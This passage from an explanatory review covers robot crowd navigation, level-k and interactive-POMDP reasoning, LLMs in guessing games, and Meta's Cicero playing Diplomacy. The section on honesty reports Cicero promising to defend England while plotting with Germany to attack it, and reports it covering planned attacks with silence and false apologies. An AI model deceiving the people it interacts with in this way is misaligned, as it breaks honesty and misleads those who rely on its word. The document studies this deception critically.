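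Chen and colleagues suggest that people affect one another strongly only some of the time, so averaging hides the benefit. Their example is a crowded scene where one pedestrian might turn towards the robot to avoid another. The network without maps slowed down and waited, while the full network steered behind both pedestrians. One would expect this choice from a robot that foresaw how one pedestrian would respond to the other. But a single scene chosen by the researchers is weak evidence, and the network produces no forecast to check. It may have learned only to avoid people who are close to others. Chen and colleagues also ran the trained program on a real Segway robot but gave no success rates for it.

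### Does better prediction improve navigation?

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, ran one robot with the same controller but different forecasts of how pedestrians would move. One assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity. The others used either one or 20 samples from S-GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians to predict the paths of everyone in a scene together.

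The experiment used a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. In the cooperative condition, three people and the robot crossed between the corners. In the aggressive condition, one person walked straight ahead and left it to the robot to avoid any collision. In the distracted condition, one person crossed the space and then quickly turned back. The table gives the average error of each forecast in metres.

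| Condition | Trials per forecast | Constant velocity | S-GAN, 1 sample | S-GAN, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 20 | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.257 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.276 |
| Distracted | 10 | 0.462 | 0.504 | 0.345 |

With 20 samples, S-GAN had 17% to 34% less error than the constant-velocity forecast, but Poddar and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to reach its goal. In their earlier simulation, the constant-velocity forecast was more accurate but gave no clear advantage in navigation either.

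S-GAN's lead may be smaller than it looks. The paper's plots for recorded and simulated crowds show the error of the best sample. If the table does too, S-GAN's figures there are based on a guess the robot could not have picked out in advance. With a single sample, S-GAN beat constant velocity only in the cooperative condition. The controller also had few ways to use a better forecast, since it chose among ten straight-line moves lasting one second each. With 10 or 20 trials per forecast, the tests could have missed a moderate improvement.

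Poddar and colleagues add that in such a small space the robot's movements affect the forecast. S-GAN predicts a path for the robot along with everyone else's. If the controller sends the robot along a different path, the predictions for the people may no longer hold.

A larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It analysed 40 sessions in which two people built towers of blocks while a robot drove between their workstations. Half of the 80 participants worked with a slim 25-kilogram robot in Michigan and half with a 227-kilogram one in Toulouse. Each pair completed five trials with the same controller, which either ignored people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would move at constant velocity, or used one of two more elaborate models, Human Scene Transformer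 (HST) or CoHAN. HST is a neural network that jointly forecasts how the people and the robot will move. CoHAN plans paths for them all on the assumption that everyone will cooperate.

Constant-velocity prediction was the most accurate at both sites, with an average error of 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 in Toulouse, compared with 1.20 and 1.09 for HST. More accurate forecasts did not make people feel more comfortable or less burdened, and were associated with slightly lower productivity for both the people and the team. The robot that ignored people visited its workstations fastest, and its teams got more done than those with HST or CoHAN. Participants found it more predictable, which may have helped them walk around it.

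This is partly because two forecasts can have the same average error but lead to different decisions. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way, whereas an equal overestimate might only make it wait. Despite HST's larger error, people walked more smoothly around the robot using it than around the one that assumed constant velocity, and they reported less discomfort than with the robot that ignored them.

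These results don't contradict the cafeteria trials. The density was 0.19 people per square metre with three people in Poddar and colleagues' test space, and 0.16 with two in Stratton and colleagues'. At densities that low, even the planner with separate forecasts was usually safe in the cafeteria. There was also little third-party behaviour to predict, since two pedestrians form only one pair, and a lone pedestrian has no other pedestrian to react to. No trial with real people has yet compared two planners that differ only in whether they model how pedestrians react to one another, in a crowd dense enough for those reactions to matter.

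### The danger of expecting people to give way

A robot can avoid freezing by assuming that people will move out of its way, but this is dangerous if they don't. Trautman rejected a model that takes the robot's path as given and predicts how the crowd will adapt to it. The model treats the robot as able to control the crowd, which would make the robot "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". Chen and colleagues simulated a robot using ORCA, which assumes that the robot and the people around it will share responsibility for avoiding a collision. The robot reached its goal in 99% of cases when people could see it, but collided in 57% when they couldn't.

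Real people may not make room for a robot even when they see it. Stratton and colleagues measured how much each side did to prevent an approaching collision. A positive score means moving to avoid the collision, and a negative score means moving towards a more direct one. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.183 towards people and they scored 0.024 towards it. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.032 and people scored −0.041, so on average people made collisions more likely. They often ignored the robot, which was smaller than the one in Toulouse, and reached around it to place blocks. In Michigan, CoHAN, which assumes that both sides cooperate equally, had the largest forecast error of any model. The robots' sizes may explain why the results differed, but so may other differences between the sites.

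People also have to notice the robot. Customers hardly noticed Trautman's first version once the cafeteria had more than 0.3 people per square metre. He gave it a wider frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Most recordings used to train these models show pedestrians making room for other pedestrians. They are good evidence of how B and C will react to each other, but weaker evidence of how either will react to a robot. IGP nevertheless uses the same interaction potential for every pair. Its predictions of how B and C will react to each other could therefore be more reliable than its predictions of how they will react to the robot, although researchers usually expect the opposite.

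IGP can also choose plans that are too optimistic. It picks the single most probable combined future, so the robot may steer towards a gap that will exist only if two strangers both step aside. Trautman's answer is that if someone keeps walking straight ahead, observations soon outweigh the model's expectation, the forecast changes, and the robot goes around them. That works if the robot can stop in time. The cafeteria robot could stop in about half a second, travelling at most 15 centimetres, but a faster or heavier machine would have to recognise an uncooperative person much earlier.

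Robots can't avoid freezing entirely unless pedestrians cooperate. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that identifies areas where a robot is likely to freeze and steers it away from them, but this only reduces freezing. Worst-case safety rules, which assume that nobody will give way, would protect people from an overconfident robot but would make it freeze again in a dense enough crowd.

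## Planning with nested models of several other agents

The crowd robots treated pedestrians as bodies that keep a certain distance from one another. A planner can instead treat the others as agents with beliefs and goals, and predict how agent B will react to agent C by working out what B expects C to do. The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents and the depth of nesting, so every practical method leaves something out, often how two particular agents other than the planner react to each other.

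### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a game that economists call the beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22, and the next steps are 15 and 10. This is level-k reasoning, with the players who choose at random at level 0. If they average 50, a level-k player picks

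s_k = 50 × (2/3)^k.

The numbers shrink towards 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by departing alone.

In a variant called cognitive hierarchy, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula that, in its simplest form, is

s_k = (2/3) × Σ_(h<k) g_k(h) × s_h,

where g_k(h) is the share of the others whom the player believes to be at level h. A level-2 player who thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1 expects an average of 40, and so picks 27 instead of 22.

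The game involves third parties, because B's number depends on what B expects of C. But all the players choose at once, so nobody reacts to anyone else's choice. A's best choice depends only on the average, so it would stay the same if B and C swapped numbers. A player can therefore do well with a good model of the typical opponent, without knowing how any two opponents relate.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) explains that when the game has only two players, the lower number always wins, because two thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two numbers. A player who picks 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the opponent is thinking. Two tests of language models, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners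 Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025), use this two-player version. They can show whether a model notices that 0 can't lose, but not whether it can predict how others will predict one another.

### Language models in the guessing game

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the many-player game 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents. For 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against "AI models like you". The other seven, mostly older or smaller, either guessed about the same for all three descriptions or changed their guesses inconsistently.

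A guess of 20 against people is sensible. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, people's guesses averaged 36.7, which puts the target at 24.5. The guess of 0 against AI models is less impressive, because the models that made it overestimated the others. Across all 28 models in Kim's data, guesses against other AIs averaged roughly 8 or 9, so the target in a game among them would have been about 6.

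Kim interprets the drop in guesses from 20 to 0 as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models have read that perfectly rational players choose 0, and associate AI with rationality. The opponents were only mentioned in the prompt, and the guesses were never played against each other.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against recorded guesses from real people. The best models won 17% of their sessions, about what each player would win in a group of six equally skilled players. Claude Opus 5 won 16%. GPT-4.1, which does no extended reasoning before it answers, won 17%, while the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 8% and 10%. A model that reasons further than its opponents will guess too low, which could explain the newer models' lower scores, but win rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

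The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) also found language models generally closer to equilibrium than people in this game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites an experiment in which leading models guessed around 18 and people guessed 37. Teo's own tests used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family. Each size settled on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. The largest picked 44.44 (two thirds of two thirds of 100) however much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. Copies of a single model therefore represent a group of people poorly, because the group's average depends on how its members differ.

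Kim's prompts each described only one kind of opponent, so a mixed group of people and language models would make the game a better test of third-party prediction. The review cites an experiment in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. A model playing against both would need to predict that the people will lower their guesses because of the other models. People may not always adjust, however. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and found that people hardly changed their strategies when language models joined.

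### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Level-k reasoning was designed for simple games in which everyone moves once. For agents that act repeatedly and see only part of their surroundings, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed the interactive POMDP in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one agent that can't observe the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-term reward. The interactive version adds the other agents' minds to the state. For agent A it is the tuple

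⟨IS, Act, T, Ω, O, R⟩.

Act is the set of combined actions of all the agents, and T gives the probability that those actions turn one physical state into another. Ω is the set of things A might observe, O gives the probability of each observation, and R is A's reward. The new element is IS, the set of interactive states. With one other agent, B, IS is S × M_B, where S is the set of physical states and M_B is the set of candidate models of B. These models can range from a fixed rule to a full description of a rational agent with its own beliefs, goals and senses.

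After A takes action a and observes o, its new belief in physical state s′ and model m′ of B is

bel′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ_(s,m) bel(s, m) × Σ_b p(b | m) × T(s′ | s, a, b) × O_A(o | s′, a, b) × Σ_q O_B(q | s′, a, b) × [m′ = m updated on b and q].

For every earlier state s and model m, A works out what B would have done (b), how the world would have changed, and how likely A's observation would then have been. It also works out what B might have observed (q) and how that would have changed B's beliefs. The square bracket equals 1 if this change in beliefs turns m into m′ and 0 otherwise.

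Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which two agents, A and B, each face the same two doors. One door hides a tiger, and an agent that opens it loses 100 points. The other hides a prize worth 10 points. An agent can open a door, or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose neither agent knows where the tiger is, and A knows that B doesn't know. Both listen. A can't hear what B hears, but B will now think the probability that the tiger is on the left is either 85% or 15%. A then takes into account the growl it heard, which came from the left.

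| Tiger's position | B's belief that it is on the left | A's probability before its own growl | After a growl from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 42.5% | 72.25% |
| Left | 15% | 7.5% | 12.75% |
| Right | 85% | 7.5% | 2.25% |
| Right | 15% | 42.5% | 12.75% |

A is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that B also thinks the left is more likely. B's belief matters because whenever either agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door, and earlier growls no longer help locate it. In a three-step version, A starts knowing nothing about B's beliefs. After hearing one growl and no creak from a door, A can predict with 97% probability that B will listen again. A planner that treats B as noise would keep using a fixed probability of 80%.

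### When B has to think about C

The framework builds its models in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model fits each of the others, a level-2 agent has beliefs about their level-1 models, and so on.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi wrote their equations for two agents but noted that they extend to more. If C joins the tiger game, A's interactive states become S × M_B × M_C. At level 1, A can foresee that B will react to the creak of C's door. A needs level 2 to foresee that B will hold back because it expects C to open one, since A's level-1 model of B contains no model of C. In this framework, predicting B's reaction to C requires nested beliefs whenever B acts on what it expects C to do, though not in every case.

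The computation required grows with both the number of agents and the depth of nesting. If A considers ten candidate models for each of five other agents, a single level has 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations of models for every physical state, and each further agent multiplies that number by ten. According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, a planner that considers up to M models per level has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary planning problems to reason at level l. With ten models, that is about ten problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, and each one can be hard to solve by itself.

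In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2009), Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduced the computation by tracking a random sample of states and models, concentrated on the most likely ones. But every sampled model of another agent needs its own sample of that agent's beliefs, so 100 samples per layer become 10,000 at two layers and a million at three.

### Counting actions instead of tracking people

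By 2015, the best general method could handle five agents in total. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, raised this to more than 1,000 by using the fact that a planner often needs to know only how many agents take each action. In their example, police assign two units of riot troops among three protest sites. Whether a protest escalates depends on the number of peaceful and disruptive protesters there, and hardly ever on who they are.

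In the experiments, each protester had four possible actions, so a thousand protesters have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 600 digits. If the planner tracks only how many protesters take each action, there are about 168 million possibilities. The planner can also ignore actions that don't matter to the site in question. If all that matters is how many of 1,000 similar protesters gather there, only 1,001 possibilities remain.

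Sonu and colleagues could compare the new method with the original for small groups. With five protesters, planning two steps ahead took the original method 603 seconds and the new one 0.60 seconds. Planning three steps ahead took 2,480 and 18 seconds, respectively. The plans had exactly the same expected value, so counting did not make them worse in this problem. With more than 1,000 protesters, the new method needed about 4.5 hours for three steps and 7 hours for four, and it also had to sample the possible observations.

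Counting works only when the agents' identities don't matter. A count can show that 40 disruptive protesters have moved to another site, but not that C went there because B did. The method also assumes that, given the physical state, the protesters' models are independent of one another. Sonu and colleagues acknowledge that their planner can't directly represent beliefs that correlate agents, though they suggest adding a correlating device to the models.

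The independence assumption can cause large errors. Suppose ten protesters always follow an eleventh, who chooses between two sites by tossing a coin. A planner that treats each person as independently going to either site half the time predicts about five followers at each. It assigns a 0.2% probability to all ten going to the same site, although they always do. The one-lane gap example shows the same error with fewer people. If the police knew about the eleventh protester, they could include her position in the planner's physical state and use it to predict where the followers will go.

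The planner makes a kind of third-party prediction, since it computes how each protester will respond to the number of others at a site. But the experiments modelled protesters as level-0 agents, which don't reason about what others will do.

### Learning the links from play

A designer can train a network to predict what other agents will do instead of specifying their beliefs. *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018) represents a game as a graph with a node for each agent and object. Arrows run to each agent from every other agent and every object. At each step, the network uses the states of the two nodes joined by each arrow to compute a message along that arrow. It then combines the messages arriving at each agent's node and predicts that agent's next action. A memory component lets the network use information from earlier steps.

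They trained the network on 500,000 recorded episodes of each of three grid games. In Cooperative Navigation, two agents have to cover two tiles. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins, but each knows only one of the two good colours and has to infer the other from its partner's choices. In Stag Hunt, an agent can pick apples alone for 5 points each, or two agents can catch a stag together for 10.

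Tacchetti and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of steps for which their network predicted every agent's action correctly. On the Coin Game and Stag Hunt, the network was more accurate than two earlier relational models, one of which is designed to infer from the recordings which agents are linked. Versions of the network without links between agents and objects did worst. All the models did about equally well on Cooperative Navigation, where there is less to predict.

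The size of a message also indicates influence. An agent was most likely to move towards or away from the object whose arrow carried the largest message. The messages between two agents were larger just before they caught a stag together than just after, and larger when apples were scarce and the agents were competing for them. To test whether the influence helped, the researchers trained another version to predict each agent's future score, with and without the arrows between the agents. Around the time of a catch, including the partner raised the predicted score. These results give an observer information about how two other agents affect each other, but they come from recorded play. The researchers didn't force one agent to act differently and watch how the other responded.

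They then built the network into a learning agent, which received the network's predictions as extra input and played with already trained partners. In two-player Stag Hunt, this agent scored above 25 after about 600,000 training steps, while an ordinary agent took a million. With four players, it needed about 500,000 steps, compared with a million for the ordinary agent. In Cooperative Navigation, it learned in half as many steps as the ordinary agent.

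Only in the four-player game does the agent have several partners who can react to one another, and the benefit was larger there. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because no experiment removed only the links among the agent's partners. The agent also received its predictions as a map of each partner's probable next position, with a separate forecast for each partner. The network used the links to compute these forecasts, but the forecasts didn't include which moves would occur together.

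### Level-k steps in traffic

GameFormer, a driving model from 2023, combines learned prediction with level-k reasoning. At level 0, it uses the map and everyone's recent movements to forecast several possible paths for each road user. At each later level, it revises each road user's paths based on the previous level's forecasts for all the others. Training rewards forecasts that match recorded driving and penalises paths that come too close to those forecast for others at the previous level. The model plans its own car's path through the same steps, so the plan and the forecasts develop together.

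GameFormer bases its forecast for each road user on its forecasts for all the others, so it represents B's response to C as well as to the car. Each level adds one more pass over the same road users, which avoids the combinatorial growth of interactive POMDPs. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, also plans by predicting all the players' moves together.

Revising everyone's forecast at once can fail at the one-lane gap. If the level-0 forecast has both cars going, the best response for each at level 1 is to wait. At level 2, each expects the other to wait, so both go. The forecasts alternate between both cars going and both waiting, and never reach the outcome in which only one yields. Agents that follow the level-k rule strictly get stuck in this cycle. GameFormer can escape it because it learns from recordings in which one driver yields, and because it keeps several possible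 paths for each car.

### When more depth makes things worse

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, showed this with pairs of LLM agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. In their simplest game, two agents choose between options X and Y for 15 rounds without communicating. They earn 5 points in each round if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. They start with a failed round, and each can see the other's last choice.

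Suppose two agents succeed if they choose different options, and both have just chosen X. A depth-0 agent doesn't predict its partner and switches to Y. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with X. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to be at depth 1 and stay, so it switches. The two agents therefore succeed when their depths differ by exactly one. Two depth-1 agents keep choosing X because each expects the other to switch.

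The table adds two harder tasks. In one, two agents must pass each other in a narrow grid. In the other, from the cooking game Overcooked, they make and deliver a soup. Lower times are better, and the time limits were 30 and 100 steps, respectively. Where the agents' positions differed, the figures average both arrangements.

| Depths of the two agents | Points, out of 75 | Steps to pass | Steps to deliver soup |
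|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 7.6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 97 |

An agent whose partner reasons at depth 0 scores perfectly when it reasons at depth 1 but gets zero at depth 2. Dagaev and colleagues found a milder effect of reasoning too deeply in the game Colonel Blotto, where strategic reasoning helped players who reached the necessary depth but gave no clear advantage to those who went further.

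Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that tracks which depth has best predicted its partner so far and responds to the action that depth predicts. It scored at least 70 points with every fixed partner. Two copies of the version that always uses the depth with the best record scored 0 together, because they kept adapting to each other in the same way. A version that chooses among the depths at random, favouring those with better records, scored 64 to 68 with a copy of itself.

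The effect also depends on there being only one right reply. When the agents had a third option and chose more randomly, pairs that had scored 0 scored between 40 and 66. The scores of agents at depths 1 and 2 fell from 75 to between 46 and 61.

All these tasks had two players, so the agent never had to predict how two others would treat each other. Its remedy of adjusting its depth to the other player's may not extend to larger groups. Two agents coordinate if one has an even depth and the other an odd one. Any three agents include at least two whose depths are both even or both odd. The agent can still adjust to B and C if it meets them in turn. But if B and C are both at depth 1 and meet in a narrow corridor, they will block each other whatever depth the agent chooses. To plan around them, it has to estimate both their depths and predict what will happen when they meet.

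## Cicero and other Diplomacy players

Players of the board game Diplomacy have to predict how their rivals will treat one another, because a private deal between two players can ruin a third player's move. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins outright.

Before each move, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and nothing they promise is binding. All seven then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains that each army or fleet has a strength of 1, which it can lend to a neighbouring unit instead of moving. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence, so one unit can't drive out another without support. Players can support each other's units, and much of the negotiation is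 about who will support whom.

### A deal that Austria can't see

Suppose it is the last move of the year. Austria has an army in Rumania, a supply centre, and another next door in Budapest. A Russian army in Ukraine and a Turkish army in Bulgaria both border Rumania, and both players want it. Serbia, another supply centre, is unowned and empty. Austria's Budapest army can either move into Serbia or stay put and support the army in Rumania.

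If Russia and Turkey have made a deal, one attacks Rumania with the other's support, at a strength of 2, and Austria holds Rumania only with support from Budapest. Without a deal, each attacks alone at a strength of 1, both attacks fail, and Austria holds Rumania without support. We can count a new centre as 1 point for Austria and a centre lost to a rival as −2, since the rival grows as Austria shrinks.

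| | Budapest supports Rumania | Budapest takes Serbia |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Turkey have a deal | 0 | −1 |
| They have no deal | 0 | +1 |

If the probability of a deal is p, taking Serbia is worth 1 − 2p on average, so Austria should defend Rumania if p is above 50%. Austria can't find out whether there is a deal by asking Russia and Turkey, because both have good reason to deny it.

As in the one-lane gap example, multiplying separate forecasts would mislead Austria. Suppose Russia and Turkey do have a deal, and each is equally likely to be the one that attacks with the other's support. Multiplying the separate forecasts gives only a 50% chance of a supported attack. Taking Serbia then looks no worse than defending, although Austria would lose Rumania every time it took Serbia.

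### Predicting orders with piKL

Meta built Cicero to play the full game against people, in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that writes messages and a planner that decides what they should propose. The planner first predicts everyone's orders.

Cicero first guesses a player's orders with a network trained to imitate people on the website webDiplomacy, where about 40,000 recorded games included the players' messages. The network estimates how likely a person would be to give each order, based on the board, recent orders and Cicero's conversations. Imitation alone is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes a case where the network gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army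 to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the network gave Belgium an 85% chance. People in the recorded games usually say thanks after a real agreement, so the network treated the thanks as evidence of one.

Cicero corrects such guesses with a search method called piKL, which assumes that players want to score well but also tend to play as people usually do. It looks for a policy π_i for each player i that maximises

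U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the player's expected score given everyone else's policies, π_−i, and τ_i is the imitation network's forecast. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from that forecast, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. In each round of the search, the probability of an order a becomes proportional to

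τ_i(a) × exp( Q_i(a) / λ ),

where Q_i(a) is the average score the order has earned in earlier rounds. The final prediction averages over all the rounds.

Suppose the imitation network gives Turkey a 20% chance of breaking a promise, and breaking it would raise Turkey's expected share of the score by 0.1. With λ at 0.3, the formula raises the chance to 26%. With λ at 0.1, the chance is 40%, and with λ at 0.01, Turkey almost certainly breaks the promise. Cicero draws λ at random from six values, which range from 0.001 to 0.3 before adjustment, so its forecast allows for both opponents who act from habit and opponents who calculate what they stand to gain.

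*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested piKL on a version of Diplomacy without messages. At one setting of λ, piKL predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation did and scored much higher. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, a program Meta then built for the same version of the game. Diplodocus ran the search over all seven players at once, so its forecast for Russia depended on its forecast for Turkey.

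### Private talks between other players

Cicero runs a separate search for each of the six pairs of players that include itself, instead of one search over all seven players. The supplement gives two reasons. A joint search would miss deals made in conversations Cicero can't see, and it would let simulated players react to conversations they can't see. For example, if Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, Cicero's forecast of France's moves shouldn't change.

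When Cicero searches over its own orders and Russia's, for example, it still needs orders for the other five players. It gets them from a second network, which predicts everyone's orders jointly from the board, without access to messages. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained this network on human games, in which players had coordinated in private, and then improved it through self-play. It can therefore learn that a Russian attack and Turkish support tend to occur together.

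The six searches produce six separate forecasts, which Cicero has to combine. It draws 1,000 sets of orders for the other players from the separate forecasts and gives each set the weight

w = p(all the orders together) / Π_j p(player j's orders),

with both probabilities taken from the second network. In the Rumania example, the separate forecasts give each of the four combinations 25%. Suppose the second network gives 40% to a Russian attack with Turkish support, 40% to the reverse, and 10% to each of the other two. The weights are then 1.6 for the two supported attacks and 0.4 for the rest, which raises the chance of a supported attack from 50% to 80%. Taking Serbia is now worth −0.6 points, so Cicero would defend.

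Cicero thus represents links between third parties, and it acts on them when it picks the best reply to the combined forecast. But this part of the forecast depends on what players in similar positions usually do. If Russia and Turkey have just quarrelled in private, Cicero can detect the quarrel only if it shows in their orders. Even a warning from Italy about a Russian–Turkish deal may have little effect. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the search for each player uses only Cicero's conversation with that player, and the network that links the others reads no messages. Italy's warning could still affect Cicero's own move a little, because Cicero slightly favours orders that a person would give after the same conversations.

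In the supplement, the researchers also tested whether allowing for coordination helps. They trained two versions of the network that estimates how good a position is for each player. One assumed that players choose their orders independently, and the other allowed for coordinated orders. Against six programs that coordinated with one another, the version that allowed for coordination scored 55 out of 100 and the other scored 47. In games among programs that did not coordinate, the version that allowed for coordination scored 22 and the other scored 26. Allowing for coordination therefore helped only when the other players coordinated. The opponents were all programs, so the test doesn't show how much it helped against people.

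### From plan to message

Once Cicero has chosen its orders, it picks an "intent" for each message, which pairs those orders with orders it aims to get the recipient to give. The recipient's orders are the ones that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly accept. The language model then writes a message that fits the intent. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or seem likely to hurt Cicero's position.

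Bakhtin and colleagues considered including third parties' actions in the intents but decided against it because richer intents would have been harder to label in the training data and harder for the planner to choose. Cicero can therefore plan to ask Turkey for support, but it has no direct way to plan a message about what Russia will do to Turkey. The filter that estimates a message's effect on the game also accounts only for how the recipient will respond to Cicero, not for what the recipient will then say to anyone else.

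People do talk about third parties. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label human messages with eight tactics, one of which was sharing information about the moves of a player outside the conversation. Players who did this more tended to gain more centres that year (a correlation of 0.18), but the same was true of all eight tactics, including apologies. Players who wrote more also used every tactic more, so the correlation is weak evidence that sharing the information helped.

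### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Talking helped Cicero coordinate with others, though not as well as people did. The supplement reports how often per game a player gave or received support for a move that then took place. The figure was 3.5 for people and 2.6 for Cicero. Cicero's figure would have been 2.1 if it had kept to the orders it planned before anyone spoke.

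Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argued in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero owed its success more to strategy than to communication. They ran 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that programs were taking part, played against copies of Cicero. The copies won 20 of the games, though they would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally skilled, because they filled 99 of the 168 seats. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people playing the same power, and this held for all seven powers.

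Cicero was less persuasive than the people it beat. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players for their planned orders before each round of talks, then checked whether they switched to an order that another player had suggested. People switched to the suggested order 21.1% of the time when the suggestion came from another person and 10.9% of the time when it came from Cicero.

In a separate set of 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, and three could send messages. Those three did best when their messages were limited to game actions, but even then they earned only 0.2 more centres than when they sent random messages from old games, which is well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. This is good evidence that Cicero doesn't need to talk to beat its own copies, but weaker evidence about games with people, who may respond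 more to what it says.

Cicero's strategy includes forecasting deals between other players, so third-party prediction may have contributed to its success even if strategy gets the credit. Neither study reports games against people in which Cicero played without the step that links those forecasts, so nobody can say how many of its wins depended on that step.

### Honesty and the plot against England

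Meta's researchers tried hard to keep Cicero honest. When they trained the model that labels messages with intents, they left out the 5% of turns most likely to involve lies. During games, Cicero based its messages on the orders it planned to give, and a filter checked for messages that contradicted them. In a small test, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions. Bakhtin and colleagues described the result as "largely honest and helpful". But Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could later break a promise that had matched its plan at the time.

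Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found a case in the game records that seems worse than a change of plan. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before reassuring England.

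Cicero's design suggests how it could deceive England without a step for inventing lies. Its contradiction filter missed about a third of the cases in its test. Its filter for messages that would harm its own position may have made deception more likely, because a message that leaves England undefended helps a planned attack on England. Cicero still deceived England, but this explanation makes long-term scheming less likely. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero considered only how its messages would affect the current turn.

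The plot also depended on Germany not warning England. Cicero's forecast for England assumed that England knew nothing of Cicero's talks with Germany, and the paper describes no step that estimates the chance that Germany would tell England. The plot is therefore evidence that Cicero could work with one player against another, but not that it foresaw what those two would say to each other.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives a milder account in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. He says Cicero generally avoided lying by going silent. If it planned to attack someone, the filters rejected every honest message about the plan, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for missing the other player's message, and this excuse worked surprisingly well.

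Outright broken promises also appear to have been rare. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected them in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken promises they flagged were real. People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice as often as they suspected other people.

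### General language models in the open harness

Cicero needed a large set of human games and several specially trained networks. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced free software, known as a harness, that lets any general language model play. The harness describes the board in text, lists the legal orders and passes messages between the players. In the main test, the model under study played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of talks before each move.

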